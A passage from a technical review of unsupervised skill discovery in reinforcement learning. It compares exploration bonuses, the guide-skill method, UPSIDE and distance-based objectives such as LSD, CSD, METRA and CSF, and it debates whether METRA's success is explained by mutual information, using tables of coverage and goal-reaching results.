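| State | Probability of skill 1, from each discriminator | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Bonus in nats | Ordinary reward in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, mostly skill 1 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.59 |
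| Familiar, shared equally | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| New | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0 |

The ordinary reward is the same in the last two rows because the average prediction is 0.5 in both. Only the bonus distinguishes the new state, which is worth revisiting, from the other. As the agent returns to the new state, the discriminators train on the same correct labels and their predictions converge, so the bonus fades and leaves only the original objective.

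The method depends on the discriminators disagreeing where they lack data. If they all extrapolate in the same wrong way, the bonus is zero even in a state that no skill has visited.

### Four Rooms

The first test used a grid of 104 cells divided into four rooms. The agent starts in the top left corner and has 20 steps, enough to reach every cell but one. Strouse and colleagues used VIC's version of the reward, in which only the final state counts, with a uniform prior. At most 103 skills can therefore be distinguished, and they provided 128 labels so that the number of labels wouldn't be the limit.

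Without a bonus, agents barely left the first room and learned fewer than 30 skills (counted as 2 to the power of the average reward in bits). One room is about a quarter of the grid, or 26 cells, so they learned about as many skills as one room has space for. With two discriminators and a bonus for disagreement between them, agents explored all four rooms and learned roughly three times as many skills, about 90 in the best runs. Two discriminators without the bonus helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from rewarding the disagreement.

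When Strouse and colleagues instead gave the agent a much simpler bonus, 1/√n for ending in a cell where it had ended n times before, it also reached all four rooms and learned a similar number of skills. Both bonuses slowed learning and made runs less consistent, and the comparison uses the best ten of 20 runs for each method. So in a grid this small, agents need some reason to visit new cells, but it doesn't have to come from the discriminator.

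### Atari

The second test used 57 Atari games, with 64 labels, 20 steps per skill and images as input. Almost every image is new, so simple counting no longer works. Strouse and colleagues replaced it with random network distillation (RND), a widely used novelty bonus. In RND, one network learns to predict the output of another with fixed random weights, and the prediction error is large on unfamiliar images.

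The table compares each addition with plain skill learning over three runs per game.

| Addition | Games with more skills | Over 5 more | Over 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several discriminators and the disagreement bonus | 52 | 18 | 6 |
| Several discriminators only | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| RND | 28 | 2 | 1 |

RND increased the number of skills in 28 of 57 games, which is what chance would give. Strouse and colleagues tried a range of weights and found that skill learning got worse as soon as the RND bonus was about as large as the skill reward, so the best weight was close to zero. They suggest that RND suits fixed rewards, whereas the skill reward keeps changing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the counting bonus in Four Rooms also had to work with a changing reward. Another possible reason is that an Atari image can be new because of an enemy or an explosion that no skill controls,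 while a new cell in Four Rooms is always a place where a skill could end.

The disagreement bonus is more reliable than RND, but its effect is often small. It helped in 52 games, and in 34 of those it added five skills or fewer. Learning more skills didn't always mean covering more ground. Strouse and colleagues counted the positions the player's character visited within an episode in six games where this is easy to measure. Coverage rose clearly in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge and was about the same in the other four.

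Getting useful disagreement from neural networks also took some work. Discriminators with hidden layers never stabilized, so Strouse and colleagues used 40 linear discriminators on top of a shared image network.

### Zero or less than zero

Campos and colleagues calculate that a new state earns zero, whereas Strouse and colleagues describe a penalty for going there. Both can be right, because the first result assumes a discriminator that knows when it has no data and the second concerns a trained network, which has to output something for every input. With ten skills, the possibilities are:

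| Discriminator in a new state | Probability for the running skill | Reward in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Falls back on the prior | 0.1 | 0 |
| Confidently names another skill | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| Has an extra class for unknown states | Approaches 0 | Approaches −∞ |
| Confidently names the running skill | 0.9 | 2.20 |

Campos and colleagues analyse the variant in the third row, in which the discriminator can output "none of the skills". This option makes the discriminator's output more accurate for states that match no skill, but it further discourages the agent from exploring.

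The case in the last row also occurs in practice. Campos and colleagues plotted the trained discriminator in the maze with narrow passages and found that it had extended the borders between the skills' territories into rooms the agent had never entered. A skill that went further into its own extended territory would have kept its high reward, but it already earned that reward near the start, so the reward gave it no incentive to explore.

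The failure can occur even without negative rewards. Strouse and colleagues found that replacing negative skill rewards with zero generally helped. (They first justified this as a tighter bound on mutual information, then corrected themselves. The bound would stay valid if the average were cut off at zero, but it may not when each reward is cut off separately.) Li and colleagues used the same cut-off when they repeated the Four Rooms experiment, and the usual logarithmic reward still produced far fewer skills than the disagreement bonus.

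A reward of zero in new states isn't enough to cause the failure either. Li and colleagues' linear reward, q(z|s) − p(z) cut off at zero, also gives nothing in a cell where the discriminator can only guess, yet it nearly matched the disagreement bonus. They attribute this to noise. With 128 skills, guessing gives each skill a probability of 0.0078. If the discriminator's estimate is 0.005 too high, the logarithmic reward rises by half a nat, a tenth of its maximum, but the linear reward rises by only half a percent of its maximum.

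Crowding may also play a part. If 128 skills share the 26 or so cells of the first room, about five end in each cell. When a skill moves to a cell of its own and the discriminator has learned to recognise it there, its logarithmic reward rises by half, from 3.24 to 4.85 nats, while its linear reward rises more than fivefold, from 0.19 to 0.99. The linear reward therefore favours empty cells over shared ones much more strongly. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they ran only three seeds.

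Better estimation can't fix all of the missing coverage, however, because some of it comes from the objective itself. The example with a hidden fact about the world, from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, uses exact probabilities instead of a learned discriminator. Even so, every set of skills that maximizes DIAYN's objective there uncovers the fact at most half the time.

*Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) adopts the disagreement bonus for a robot that learns from recorded movements, and describes pessimistic exploration as a "dead loop". Early in training, all labels produce similar movements, so the discriminator can't learn to tell them apart, and the policy gets no useful reward for making them differ. This loop starts because the skills overlap rather than because data is missing. Once the discriminators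 have trained on enough of the overlapping movements, their predictions should all be similarly uncertain and the bonus should vanish, so it helps only if it leads the robot to new states before then.

### Exploration and diversity pull apart

RND does better in later experiments with robots. *AMPED* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines it with a second exploration reward, for reaching states far from recently visited ones, and a reward for skills whose states are easy to tell apart. The agents first trained without task rewards, then attempted tasks such as walking and jumping. Leaving RND out lowered the total score by 21.1 percent for a two-legged walker and 16.2 percent for a four-legged robot, but made almost no difference for a robot arm.

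This doesn't contradict the Atari result. Cho and colleagues measured task scores instead of the number of skills, and their robots receive joint angles and speeds rather than images full of moving objects. They also replaced the discriminator with a contrastive reward, which compares states from the same skill with states from other skills. Any of these differences could explain why RND helped.

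Cho and colleagues also measured how often exploration and diversity conflict. Each reward implies a direction in which to change the policy network's weights, and two directions conflict if following one undoes some of the progress along the other (if their inner product is negative). The two rewards conflicted in 99.97 percent of the training samples for the walker and the four-legged robot, and in 78 percent for the arm. Before each update, they therefore choose one of the two directions at random and remove the part that conflicts with the other.

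Without this correction, scores fell by 4.3 percent for the walker, 9.3 percent for the four-legged robot and 26.5 percent for the arm. The correction helped most for the arm, where conflicts were least common, which suggests that how often conflicts occur is a poor predictor of how much harm they do.

Cho and colleagues trained six skills with each of several methods in the tree-shaped maze that Campos and colleagues had used. DIAYN's skills were easy to tell apart but left parts of the maze unvisited. CIC, whose reward has no term for telling skills apart, produced skills that reached almost everywhere but overlapped. Their own method did well on both counts, though they judged this from plots of the trajectories.

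### When a bonus isn't enough

An exploration bonus rewards the agent for reaching a new state but doesn't guide it there. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance*, argue that this makes bonuses less useful as mazes get harder. They also point out that a bonus based on disagreement between discriminators can run out. If one skill reaches a new room first and stays there long enough for the discriminators to agree, no bonus is left to draw the other skills in. Rewards for rare states do keep pushing skills away from crowded areas, but in no particular direction.

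Their alternative is to use one skill to guide the others. The algorithm takes a random walk from the end point of every skill and chooses as the guide the skill whose walk ends in the emptiest region. Skills that the discriminator still confuses then lose reward in proportion to how much their actions differ from the guide's, so they follow it through the known part of the maze. The penalty weakens as they become recognisable, which lets them spread out at the far end. If nearly all skills are already recognisable, the algorithm adds new ones to follow the guide.

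Kim and colleagues divided each maze into 100 squares and counted how many the skills reached. The figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs, and the last column is for the simulated four-legged ant. SMM and APS add rewards for rarely visited states.

| Method | Y-shaped maze | W-shaped maze | S-shaped maze | Bottleneck maze | Ant in a Π-shaped maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 69.8 | 71.5 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 22.5 |
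| SMM | 89.2 | 73.4 | 55.0 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| APS | 90.0 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 61.9 | 26.3 |
| Disagreement bonus | 87.2 | 85.0 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 22.9 |
| UPSIDE | 88.2 | 90.2 | 69.9 | 78.9 | 29.9 |
| Guide skill | 99.1 | 98.3 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 39.0 |

The table mostly supports them. All three bonuses added 17 to 20 points in the Y-shaped maze, but no more than 10 in the bottleneck maze and 4 for the ant. The exception is APS, which did very well in the S-shaped maze. Every method covered at least 97 percent of an empty square, so DIAYN struggles with walls rather than distance itself.

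The disagreement bonus may deserve a longer trial. Kim and colleagues found that none of the exploration bonuses helped on simulated cheetah and four-legged robots, which they attribute to the training budget of two million steps. They say Strouse and colleagues needed billions of steps even for the grid world. For anyone training a physical robot, though, needing that many steps is a weakness of the method.

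UPSIDE, the strongest competitor in most of these mazes, doesn't use a bonus either. Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues (2021), in *Direct then Diffuse*, designed it around a trade-off that also arises with DIAYN's entropy term. Random actions cover more ground, but they make it harder for a skill to reach any particular place. UPSIDE splits each skill into two parts. The first moves to a region using little randomness, and the second acts randomly once there. Only the states from the second part count towards recognisability.

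The algorithm keeps adding skills as long as the discriminator can recognise every one well enough, and removes the least recognisable if it can't. New skills then start where an established one ends, so the set grows outwards like a tree. A skill that always starts in the same place can't go further than its episode allows, whatever bonus it receives, and starting from the end of another skill gets round this limit. Kamienny and colleagues also found that rewards between 0 and 1 worked better than logarithmic ones, which agrees with the results of Li and colleagues.

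The tree's drawback is that the agent must run every skill on the path to a distant region, in order, to reach it. With the guide method, the agent can get there using a single skill, but the method needs extra steps for random walks. Choosing the guide by distance from the other skills, without the random walks, cut coverage of the bottleneck maze from 86 to 70 percent.

Even with a guide, the ant reached only 39 percent of its hardest maze. All the methods in the table except APS and UPSIDE keep DIAYN's skill reward and add to it. *COLLIE* (2026) lists two further approaches that change the reward itself. One removes what *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) calls the anti-exploration term, and the other ties the reward to the distance a skill travels. With a distance-based reward, Kim and colleagues' ant covered 38.8 percent of the same maze without a guide and 45.8 percent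 with one.

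## Distance: METRA and the reply from mutual information

A reward based on distance can help where DIAYN's reward fails, because mutual information does not depend on how far apart skills are. Suppose an agent has two equally likely skills, and each always stops at its own fixed point. As long as the sensors can distinguish the two points, the final position identifies the skill. The mutual information is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whether the points are 20 metres or 1 centimetre apart, so the agent gains no reward by walking further.

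Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, state the problem in general form. For any invertible function f,

I(f(S);Z) = I(S;Z)

Shrinking or stretching the whole environment is an invertible transformation, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged. The objection applies even to a perfect discriminator, so it is more fundamental than the problem that a discriminator gives low reward in new states.

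Noise weakens the objection only slightly, because it gives the agent a reason to keep a minimum gap between skills but not to widen it. If each skill's end point varies with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, two skills that aim for points 1 centimetre apart overlap almost completely, and the agent gains by separating them. At 1 metre apart they hardly overlap, and the agent has no incentive to separate them further.

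### Which distance?

Park, Lee and colleagues build on Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), a method from 2022. In LSD, each skill is a vector z, and a network φ maps every state to a point in a space with the same number of dimensions as z. The policy and φ together maximize

E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

The inner product (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz is large when the step from s to s′ produces a large change in φ in the direction of z. The Lipschitz constraint keeps distances between φ's outputs from exceeding distances between the states themselves, so the agent has to travel farther to earn more reward. Without the constraint, training could increase the reward simply by scaling up φ's outputs.

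LSD's weakness is that it measures the straight-line distance between states, treated as lists of numbers. In a simulated task where a robot arm can push an object across a table, the state includes the positions of both the gripper and the object. Waving the gripper covers plenty of distance and is much easier than moving the object. Park, Lee and colleagues found that the skills learned by both LSD and DIAYN moved the gripper but not the object.

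Their own method, Controllability-aware Skill Discovery (CSD), measures how unusual a step is. A second network predicts the next state as a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s), and the distance is

d(s,s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s))

A step counts as longer the more rarely the current skills produce it. Once the arm can wave its gripper in every direction, doing so brings little reward, and pushing the object brings more. CSD learned to push the object in many directions without being instructed to attend to it.

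This d isn't a proper distance, since it may be asymmetric and a detour may be shorter than the direct route. Park, Lee and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to be one. If d is 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C and 5 from A to C, then φ can place A and C at most 2 apart, because it must keep each of them within 1 of B. The constraint therefore turns any non-negative function into a usable distance. Cathomen and colleagues explain that LSD, CSD and METRA share one objective and differ in the distance they use.

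None of this works well with camera images, because the number of pixels that change is a poor measure of how far the robot has moved. A flickering light can change every pixel while the robot stands still, and a long walk across a plain floor may change very few.

### METRA

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaced these distances with temporal distance, the smallest number of environment steps needed to get from one state to another. Temporal distance depends only on what the agent can do, so it is the same whether the state is a list of joint angles or an image. It also accounts for walls, unlike the straight-line reward in EDL, the three-stage method of Campos and colleagues.

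Their derivation starts from the definition of mutual information as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares the joint distribution p(s,z) with p(s)p(z), the distribution that would result if states and skills had nothing to do with each other. Park, Rybkin and Levine keep the two distributions but compare them with the Wasserstein distance:

I_W(S;Z) = W(p(s,z), p(s)p(z))

This quantity is called the Wasserstein dependency measure. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For the two skills with fixed end points, making the end point independent of the skill means moving half of each skill's probability to the other point. If only movement between states counts, the work is half the distance between the points, which is 10 metres when they are 20 metres apart and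 half a centimetre when they are 1 centimetre apart.

Nobody can compute this directly for a robot, but a standard theorem, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, gives an equivalent form:

I_W(S;Z) = max over f of { E over p(s,z) of f(s,z) − E over p(s)p(z) of f(s,z) }

The function f scores how well a state matches a skill, and its value can't change by more than the distance between its inputs. Three simplifications turn this into a reward:

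1. Write f(s,z) as φ(s)ᵀψ(z), the inner product of two vectors. With enough dimensions, this form can approximate any continuous f.
2. Score only the final state, as VIC does. The final φ(s_T) is φ(s₀) plus the sum of all the steps in between, so the score splits into one reward per step.
3. Replace ψ(z) with z itself, and centre the prior so that the average z is zero. The term for independent states and skills then disappears.

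The result is the METRA objective:

maximize E[Σ_t (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t))ᵀz], subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for all neighbouring states s and s′

Two states are neighbours if one environment step leads from one to the other. Limiting how much φ changes between neighbours is enough to limit how much it changes over any route. If the shortest route from u to v takes k steps, and φ moves by at most 1 at each step, then φ(u) and φ(v) are at most k apart.

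Because of these simplifications, METRA maximizes an approximation to the Wasserstein measure. Limiting φ and ψ separately isn't equivalent to limiting f, as Park, Rybkin and Levine acknowledge, and using z in place of ψ(z) restricts skills to straight lines in the space of φ.

### The training loop

There is no discriminator. The network φ takes its place, and training alternates between φ and the policy:

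1. The algorithm draws a skill z, runs it for an episode and stores the steps.
2. It updates φ to increase (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz + λ·min(ε, 1 − ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖²) on stored steps.
3. It raises the penalty weight λ if φ breaks the limit and lowers λ if φ respects it.
4. Soft actor-critic updates the policy with the reward r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz.

The constant ε is 0.001. It stops φ from earning extra credit for steps that are shorter than the limit.

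For example, suppose an agent starts in cell 0 of a corridor with cells numbered from −10 to 10. It has ten steps, each of which can move it one cell, and two skills, z = +1 and z = −1. The function φ(s) = s, which returns the cell number, satisfies the constraint because neighbouring cells differ by 1. DIAYN's reward assumes a perfect discriminator.

| What the two skills do | DIAYN's reward per step, in nats | METRA's total reward |
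|---|---|---|
| Move one cell, in opposite directions, and stop | 0.69 | 1 |
| Move five cells, in opposite directions, and stop | 0.69 | 5 |
| Walk to opposite ends | 0.69 | 10 |
| Both walk to the right-hand end | 0 | 0 on average |

DIAYN's reward is the same in the first three rows, so the agent has no reason to leave the middle of the corridor. METRA's total reward is the distance from the first cell to the last, counted as positive in the direction of z and negative in the other. In the last row, both skills move the same way, so skill +1 earns 10 and skill −1 earns −10. METRA therefore still requires the skills to differ.

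METRA can also reward the agent for entering unvisited cells. Suppose that early in training skill +1 has only reached cell 2. The network has learned that φ rises from cell 0 to cell 2, and a smooth network will often continue the slope into cell 3. Moving there would then earn a further reward, whereas a discriminator already gives its full reward in cell 2. This extrapolation is not guaranteed, but the network's errors in unvisited cells now tend to favor exploration.

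### What φ keeps

A robot's state has far more dimensions than the skill vector, so φ has to leave most of them out. Park, Rybkin and Levine prove that in a simplified version of METRA with a linear φ, φ keeps the directions in which states are furthest apart in time. This is similar to principal component analysis, which summarizes data by the directions in which they vary most.

Of all the changes an ant robot can make to its 29-number state, moving across the floor takes the longest. Changing a leg's angle takes a few time steps, but crossing the arena takes hundreds. With a two-dimensional z, METRA's φ therefore learned the ant's x and y coordinates. It also learned these coordinates for a humanoid robot seen only through a camera. Methods that reward every kind of novelty did worse, because an ant can keep finding new combinations of joint angles while staying in place.

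The map also provides a way to reach goals without further training. For a goal g, the agent picks the skill that points towards it:

z = (φ(g) − φ(s)) / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖

### Coverage and downstream tasks

Park, Rybkin and Levine compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five environments. The ant and half cheetah received their usual state, while a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen received only 64-by-64-pixel images. The floor under the two walking robots had a colour gradient, so a camera image revealed where the robot was. No method used early termination or a discriminator restricted to position, both of which had helped in earlier experiments.

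The METRA paper measured coverage by dividing the floor into squares one unit wide and counting the squares that 48 randomly drawn skills visited, over eight random seeds. Among the skill discovery methods, METRA covered the most in all five environments. It was the only method that learned to walk around in the two image-based walking environments. LSD learned to do so with state inputs but not with images, which fits the argument about pixels. DIAYN and DADS covered little ground even with state inputs.

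In the downstream tests, a high-level controller chose a new skill every 25 or 50 steps. METRA was best or close to best in all five tasks:

| Task | Where the goals were | Distance that counted as reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah, one goal | Up to 100 units forwards or backwards | 3 units |
| Half cheetah, hurdles | A series of hurdles | One point per hurdle cleared |
| Ant, four goals in turn | Up to 7.5 units away along each axis | 3 units |
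| Four-legged robot, from images | Up to 7.5 units away along each axis | 3 units |
| Humanoid, from images | Up to 5 units away along each axis | 3 units |

The image-based tasks are easier than they sound, because a humanoid that never moves from the centre is already within 3 units of about 28 percent of the possible goals, and a motionless four-legged robot is close enough to about 13 percent. The five tasks without a controller, in which the agent picks skills with the formula for z, are a better test. In these tasks, the humanoid's goals were up to 10 units away along each axis and the four-legged robot's up to 15. METRA did best on all five, ahead of LEXA, a method designed for reaching goals.

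### What temporal distance misses

Distances in φ are the same in both directions, but the number of steps between two states often isn't. Suppose a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 50 to climb back. The limit for neighbours keeps the top and bottom at most 1 apart in φ, even though the climb takes 50 steps. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) includes a short proof that no symmetric distance can be exact in such a world, because it must give the same number for both directions. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) uses asymmetric distances for this reason. Park, Rybkin and Levine suggest the same fix and argue that the problem was small in their environments, where robots could mostly retrace their steps.

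Repetitive movement is harder for METRA to handle. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025), which teaches a simulated humanoid using recorded movements, describes every state relative to the humanoid's own body. After a full stride, the body returns to its starting pose, so φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) and METRA's total reward are both zero unless the state also includes the humanoid's position. The paper builds on DIAYN instead, because a discriminator can recognise a gait from its poses.

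METRA also favours fast movement, since the reward grows with the distance covered in an episode. Cathomen and colleagues point out that users may not want a robot that always moves as fast as possible, and propose a variant in which the skill also controls the speed.

### The reply: METRA as mutual information

In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng and colleagues asked whether METRA's success shows that mutual information is the wrong objective. They argue that most of METRA's advantage can be explained within mutual information skill learning (MISL), the family that includes VIC and DIAYN. They treat the network φ and the policy separately.

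For φ, they start from the same lower bound that VIC and DIAYN use, but the discriminator sees a step from s to s′ instead of a single state. They give it a particular form:

q(z|s,s′) = p(z) exp[(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz] / E over z′ of exp[(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz′]

Here z′ is a skill drawn at random from the prior. Putting this q into log q − log p gives

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz] − E[log E over z′ of exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz′)]

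This is a contrastive bound. Its positive term rises when a step in φ lines up with the skill that produced it. Its negative term falls when the step also lines up with randomly drawn skills. The positive term is exactly what METRA maximizes. METRA has no negative term, but it does have a penalty on long steps, and Zheng and colleagues show that the two are nearly the same. If the skills are unit vectors in d dimensions, then for short steps

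log E over z′ of exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz′) ≈ ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖² / 2d

With two-dimensional skills and a step of length 1, the exact value is 0.236 and the approximation gives 0.25. The approximation gets worse for longer steps. At length 3, the exact value is 1.59 and the approximation gives 2.25.

Zheng and colleagues argue that METRA's limit on step length applies only to the average. METRA uses a single weight λ for all steps, so they reason that φ can make some steps too long if others are short enough. In a test with the ant, the squared step lengths averaged 0.988 and varied around this value, so they conclude that φ doesn't keep every step within the limit.

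This overlooks ε in METRA's loss. Suppose two steps have squared lengths of 0.5 and 1.5. Their average is 1, which satisfies a limit of 1 on the average. But METRA caps the short step's contribution at 0.001, while the long step contributes −0.5, so λ keeps rising until the long step shrinks. Zheng and colleagues ignore ε because it is so small, but the limit is strict because ε is small. METRA's constraint is therefore closer to the one that Park, Rybkin and Levine intended than the reply suggests. A few small violations of the constraint are consistent with either account.

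Zheng and colleagues replaced METRA's loss for φ with the contrastive bound and changed nothing else, and the ant covered as much ground as before. So the Wasserstein measure isn't necessary for METRA's results, at least on the ant.

### The term that METRA leaves out

Unlike VIC and DIAYN, METRA doesn't train its policy on the whole bound. The policy receives only the positive term as a reward, without the penalty for steps that match randomly drawn skills. In the notation of the contrastive bound,

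METRA's reward = full reward + log E over z′ of exp((φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz′)

The added quantity grows with the length of the step, so it favours movement. Equivalently, the full reward contains a term that discourages movement. Zheng and colleagues call this the anti-exploration term.

The corridor shows its effect. With skills +1 and −1, the anti-exploration term for a step of length x is −log cosh x, and the rewards per step are:

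| Step in φ, in the direction of the skill | METRA's reward | Full mutual information reward, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (the wrong way) | −1.00 | −1.43 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 0.69 |

The full reward levels off at ln 2, its maximum for two skills. Once a step is long enough to identify the skill, making it longer adds almost nothing to the reward. This is the original objection in a new form. Without the anti-exploration term, the reward has no such maximum.

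The full reward also subtracts 0.43 from every step of length 1, whatever its direction. Moving therefore yields more reward than standing still only if the agent goes in the right direction more than about 72 percent of the time. With METRA's reward, anything over half is enough. An untrained policy is right about half the time, so the full reward may discourage movement before the agent has learned anything, unless φ shrinks the steps first.

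Zheng and colleagues interpret the change through the information bottleneck, an idea from information theory. It means keeping the information that matters for some purpose while compressing away the rest. They show that METRA's policy objective is approximately a lower bound on

I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′;φ(S′) − φ(S))

The policy should take steps that are informative about the skill, while the change in φ at each step carries as little other information as possible. On this reading, METRA still maximizes a mutual information, but subtracts a second one from it.

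### Contrastive successor features

If this account is right, METRA should work without the Wasserstein machinery. Zheng and colleagues built a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), to test this. It keeps METRA's reward and makes two main changes.

CSF trains φ on the contrastive bound directly, comparing each step with 256 other skills from the same batch. This removes λ, its starting value, its learning rate and ε. CSF adds one setting, a factor ξ = 5 on the negative term. Since that term is never positive, the result is still a lower bound on mutual information, but a looser one.

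CSF's other change is to the critic. METRA's critic outputs a single number for each state, action and skill. In CSF, it outputs a vector ψ(s,a,z), called the successor features, which is the discounted sum of the future steps φ(s′) − φ(s). Because the reward is the inner product of each step with z, the predicted total reward is ψ(s,a,z)ᵀz, and the policy picks actions that make it large.

Zheng and colleagues tested CSF in METRA's five environments plus Robobin, in which a robot arm moves objects on a table, with ten random seeds each. CSF's coverage matched METRA's in four of the six, was much higher in Robobin and was lower with the image-based four-legged robot. When the agents had to reach goals without further training, CSF did better than METRA with the ant but worse with the four-legged robot, the humanoid and the kitchen. With a high-level controller, CSF again did better with the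 ant and worse with the four-legged robot, and it did about equally well in the other three tasks.

Zheng and colleagues used a stricter measure of goal-reaching than usual. They counted the share of time the agent spent at the goal, so a robot that ran straight through it scored badly. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the objective, because some settings differed too. On the humanoid, for example, CSF's skills had eight dimensions and METRA's had two.

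Two ablations on the ant give more evidence about the cause. CSF failed to learn useful skills when the policy received the full mutual information reward, including the anti-exploration term. It also failed when Zheng and colleagues replaced the inner product (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz with other formulas, such as a single network that takes both s and s′ and returns a vector to compare with z.

The corridor suggests why the formula matters. If the agent stands still, φ(s′) − φ(s) is zero for every skill, so the agent has to move for the inner product to distinguish its skills. A single network that takes both states as input can instead learn that standing in cell −1 means skill −1, which brings back the static skills of DIAYN. Zheng and colleagues similarly suggest that the inner product helps by tying skills to changes of state rather than to individual states.

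### What remains in dispute

Both methods use the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, represent skills as vectors and choose a skill for a goal with the same formula. Park, Rybkin and Levine had already noted that the fuller version of their objective resembles contrastive learning, and they proposed combining the two. The two groups still disagree about why the reward works, with Park, Rybkin and Levine crediting the distance and Zheng and colleagues crediting mutual information combined with suitable design choices.

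The experiments support part of each position. The ant covers as much ground with a contrastive loss as with METRA's own, so the Wasserstein derivation isn't essential. But maximizing mutual information alone failed in CSF too, as Park, Rybkin and Levine had said it did in earlier methods. The formulas that failed in the other ablation were also attempts to maximize mutual information. The amount of information the skills carry therefore can't explain why some methods succeed and others fail. The difference seems to come from the reward favoring movement, which is hard to derive from mutual information.

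CSF can also end up rewarding distance. In the corridor, if the agent always moves in the right direction, the contrastive bound without the factor ξ keeps rising as φ makes the steps longer. With ξ = 5, the bound is highest when every step has a length of about 0.2. If all steps in φ are about equally long, then φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) can't exceed that length times the number of steps, so the agent can only get a large total by going to states that take many steps to reach. CSF thus has a soft limit on step length, while METRA has an explicit one. The calculation covers only this simple case, but it explains how two different losses can lead to similar skills.

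*Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) also connects contrastive learning with temporal distance. It learns how many steps apart two states are by training a network to tell real pairs of earlier and later states from random pairs. The learned distance can be asymmetric and works in noisy environments, so it avoids the problem with the ledge. The paper uses this distance as a novelty bonus, not to learn skills.

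On the side of mutual information, Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that CSF's φ can recover the true state of the environment. Eysenbach is an author of this paper as well as of DIAYN and *Can a MISL Fly?*. The proof says that

φ(o′) − φ(o) = A(s′ − s)

for some fixed matrix A, where o is what the agent observes, such as an image, and s is the underlying state. A camera image of a robot in a maze would then yield the robot's position, up to stretching and rotation. The proof needs the inner product and skills that an ideal discriminator can tell apart from single steps, which helps explain why the choice of formula mattered so much in the ablation. Reizinger and colleagues also show that a policy that maximizes the entropy of its actions can't be diverse in this sense,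 because it behaves the same way under every skill.

The assumptions are strong. Every change of state must have the same length and cluster around the direction of the skill, and the skills must span every dimension of the state. An ant with 29 numbers in its state and a two-dimensional skill doesn't meet the last condition, so φ can recover only a two-dimensional summary of the state. The proof also assumes that the skills are already diverse, so it shows what φ learns once exploration has worked, but not how the agent came to explore.

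*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) proves that such representations leave out features of the state that have no bearing on what the agent can control. This is an advantage of the information view. Temporal distance alone doesn't guarantee it, because a slowly changing background that the agent can't influence may also put states many steps apart.

### Tests on harder problems

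Later comparisons mostly confirm that METRA improves on DIAYN. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) used each method to build a starting library of skills for simulated robots. METRA generally did better, both alone and as part of the larger system, though further training refined the skills from both methods.

METRA still doesn't cover everything within reach. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds the symmetry of the robot's body into the skills. The ant robot looks the same after a quarter turn, so a gait that carries it north can also carry it east. Using these skills, the ant and a four-legged robot trained from images covered more ground than with METRA, and needed less training.

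The most demanding comparison of METRA and CSF comes from Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*. They froze the skills and trained a high-level controller to reach random goals. The robot started at the centre in half of the tasks, as it had during skill learning, and at a random place in the other half. The table gives success rates averaged over four seeds, including those for GenDa, their own method.

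| Robot and input | Start | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, images | Centre | 36% | 35% | 48% |
| Humanoid, images | Random | 18% | 16% | 30% |
| Four-legged robot, images | Centre | 40% | 60% | 64% |
| Four-legged robot, images | Random | 18% | 30% | 40% |
| Humanoid, state | Centre | 35% | 52% | 83% |
| Humanoid, state | Random | 8% | 4% | 68% |
| Four-legged robot, state | Centre | 50% | 81% | 78% |
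| Four-legged robot, state | Random | 1% | 4% | 35% |
| Dog, state | Centre | 1% | 1% | 55% |
| Dog, state | Random | 0% | 0% | 53% |

When the robot started from the centre, METRA did better than CSF with the four-legged robot, as in Zheng and colleagues' tests. With the humanoid, the two did equally well with image inputs, and METRA's lead with state inputs is uncertain because CSF's results varied widely between seeds. The choice between the two objectives matters much less than where the robot starts. With state inputs, moving the starting point away from the centre cut both methods' results to 8 percent or less.

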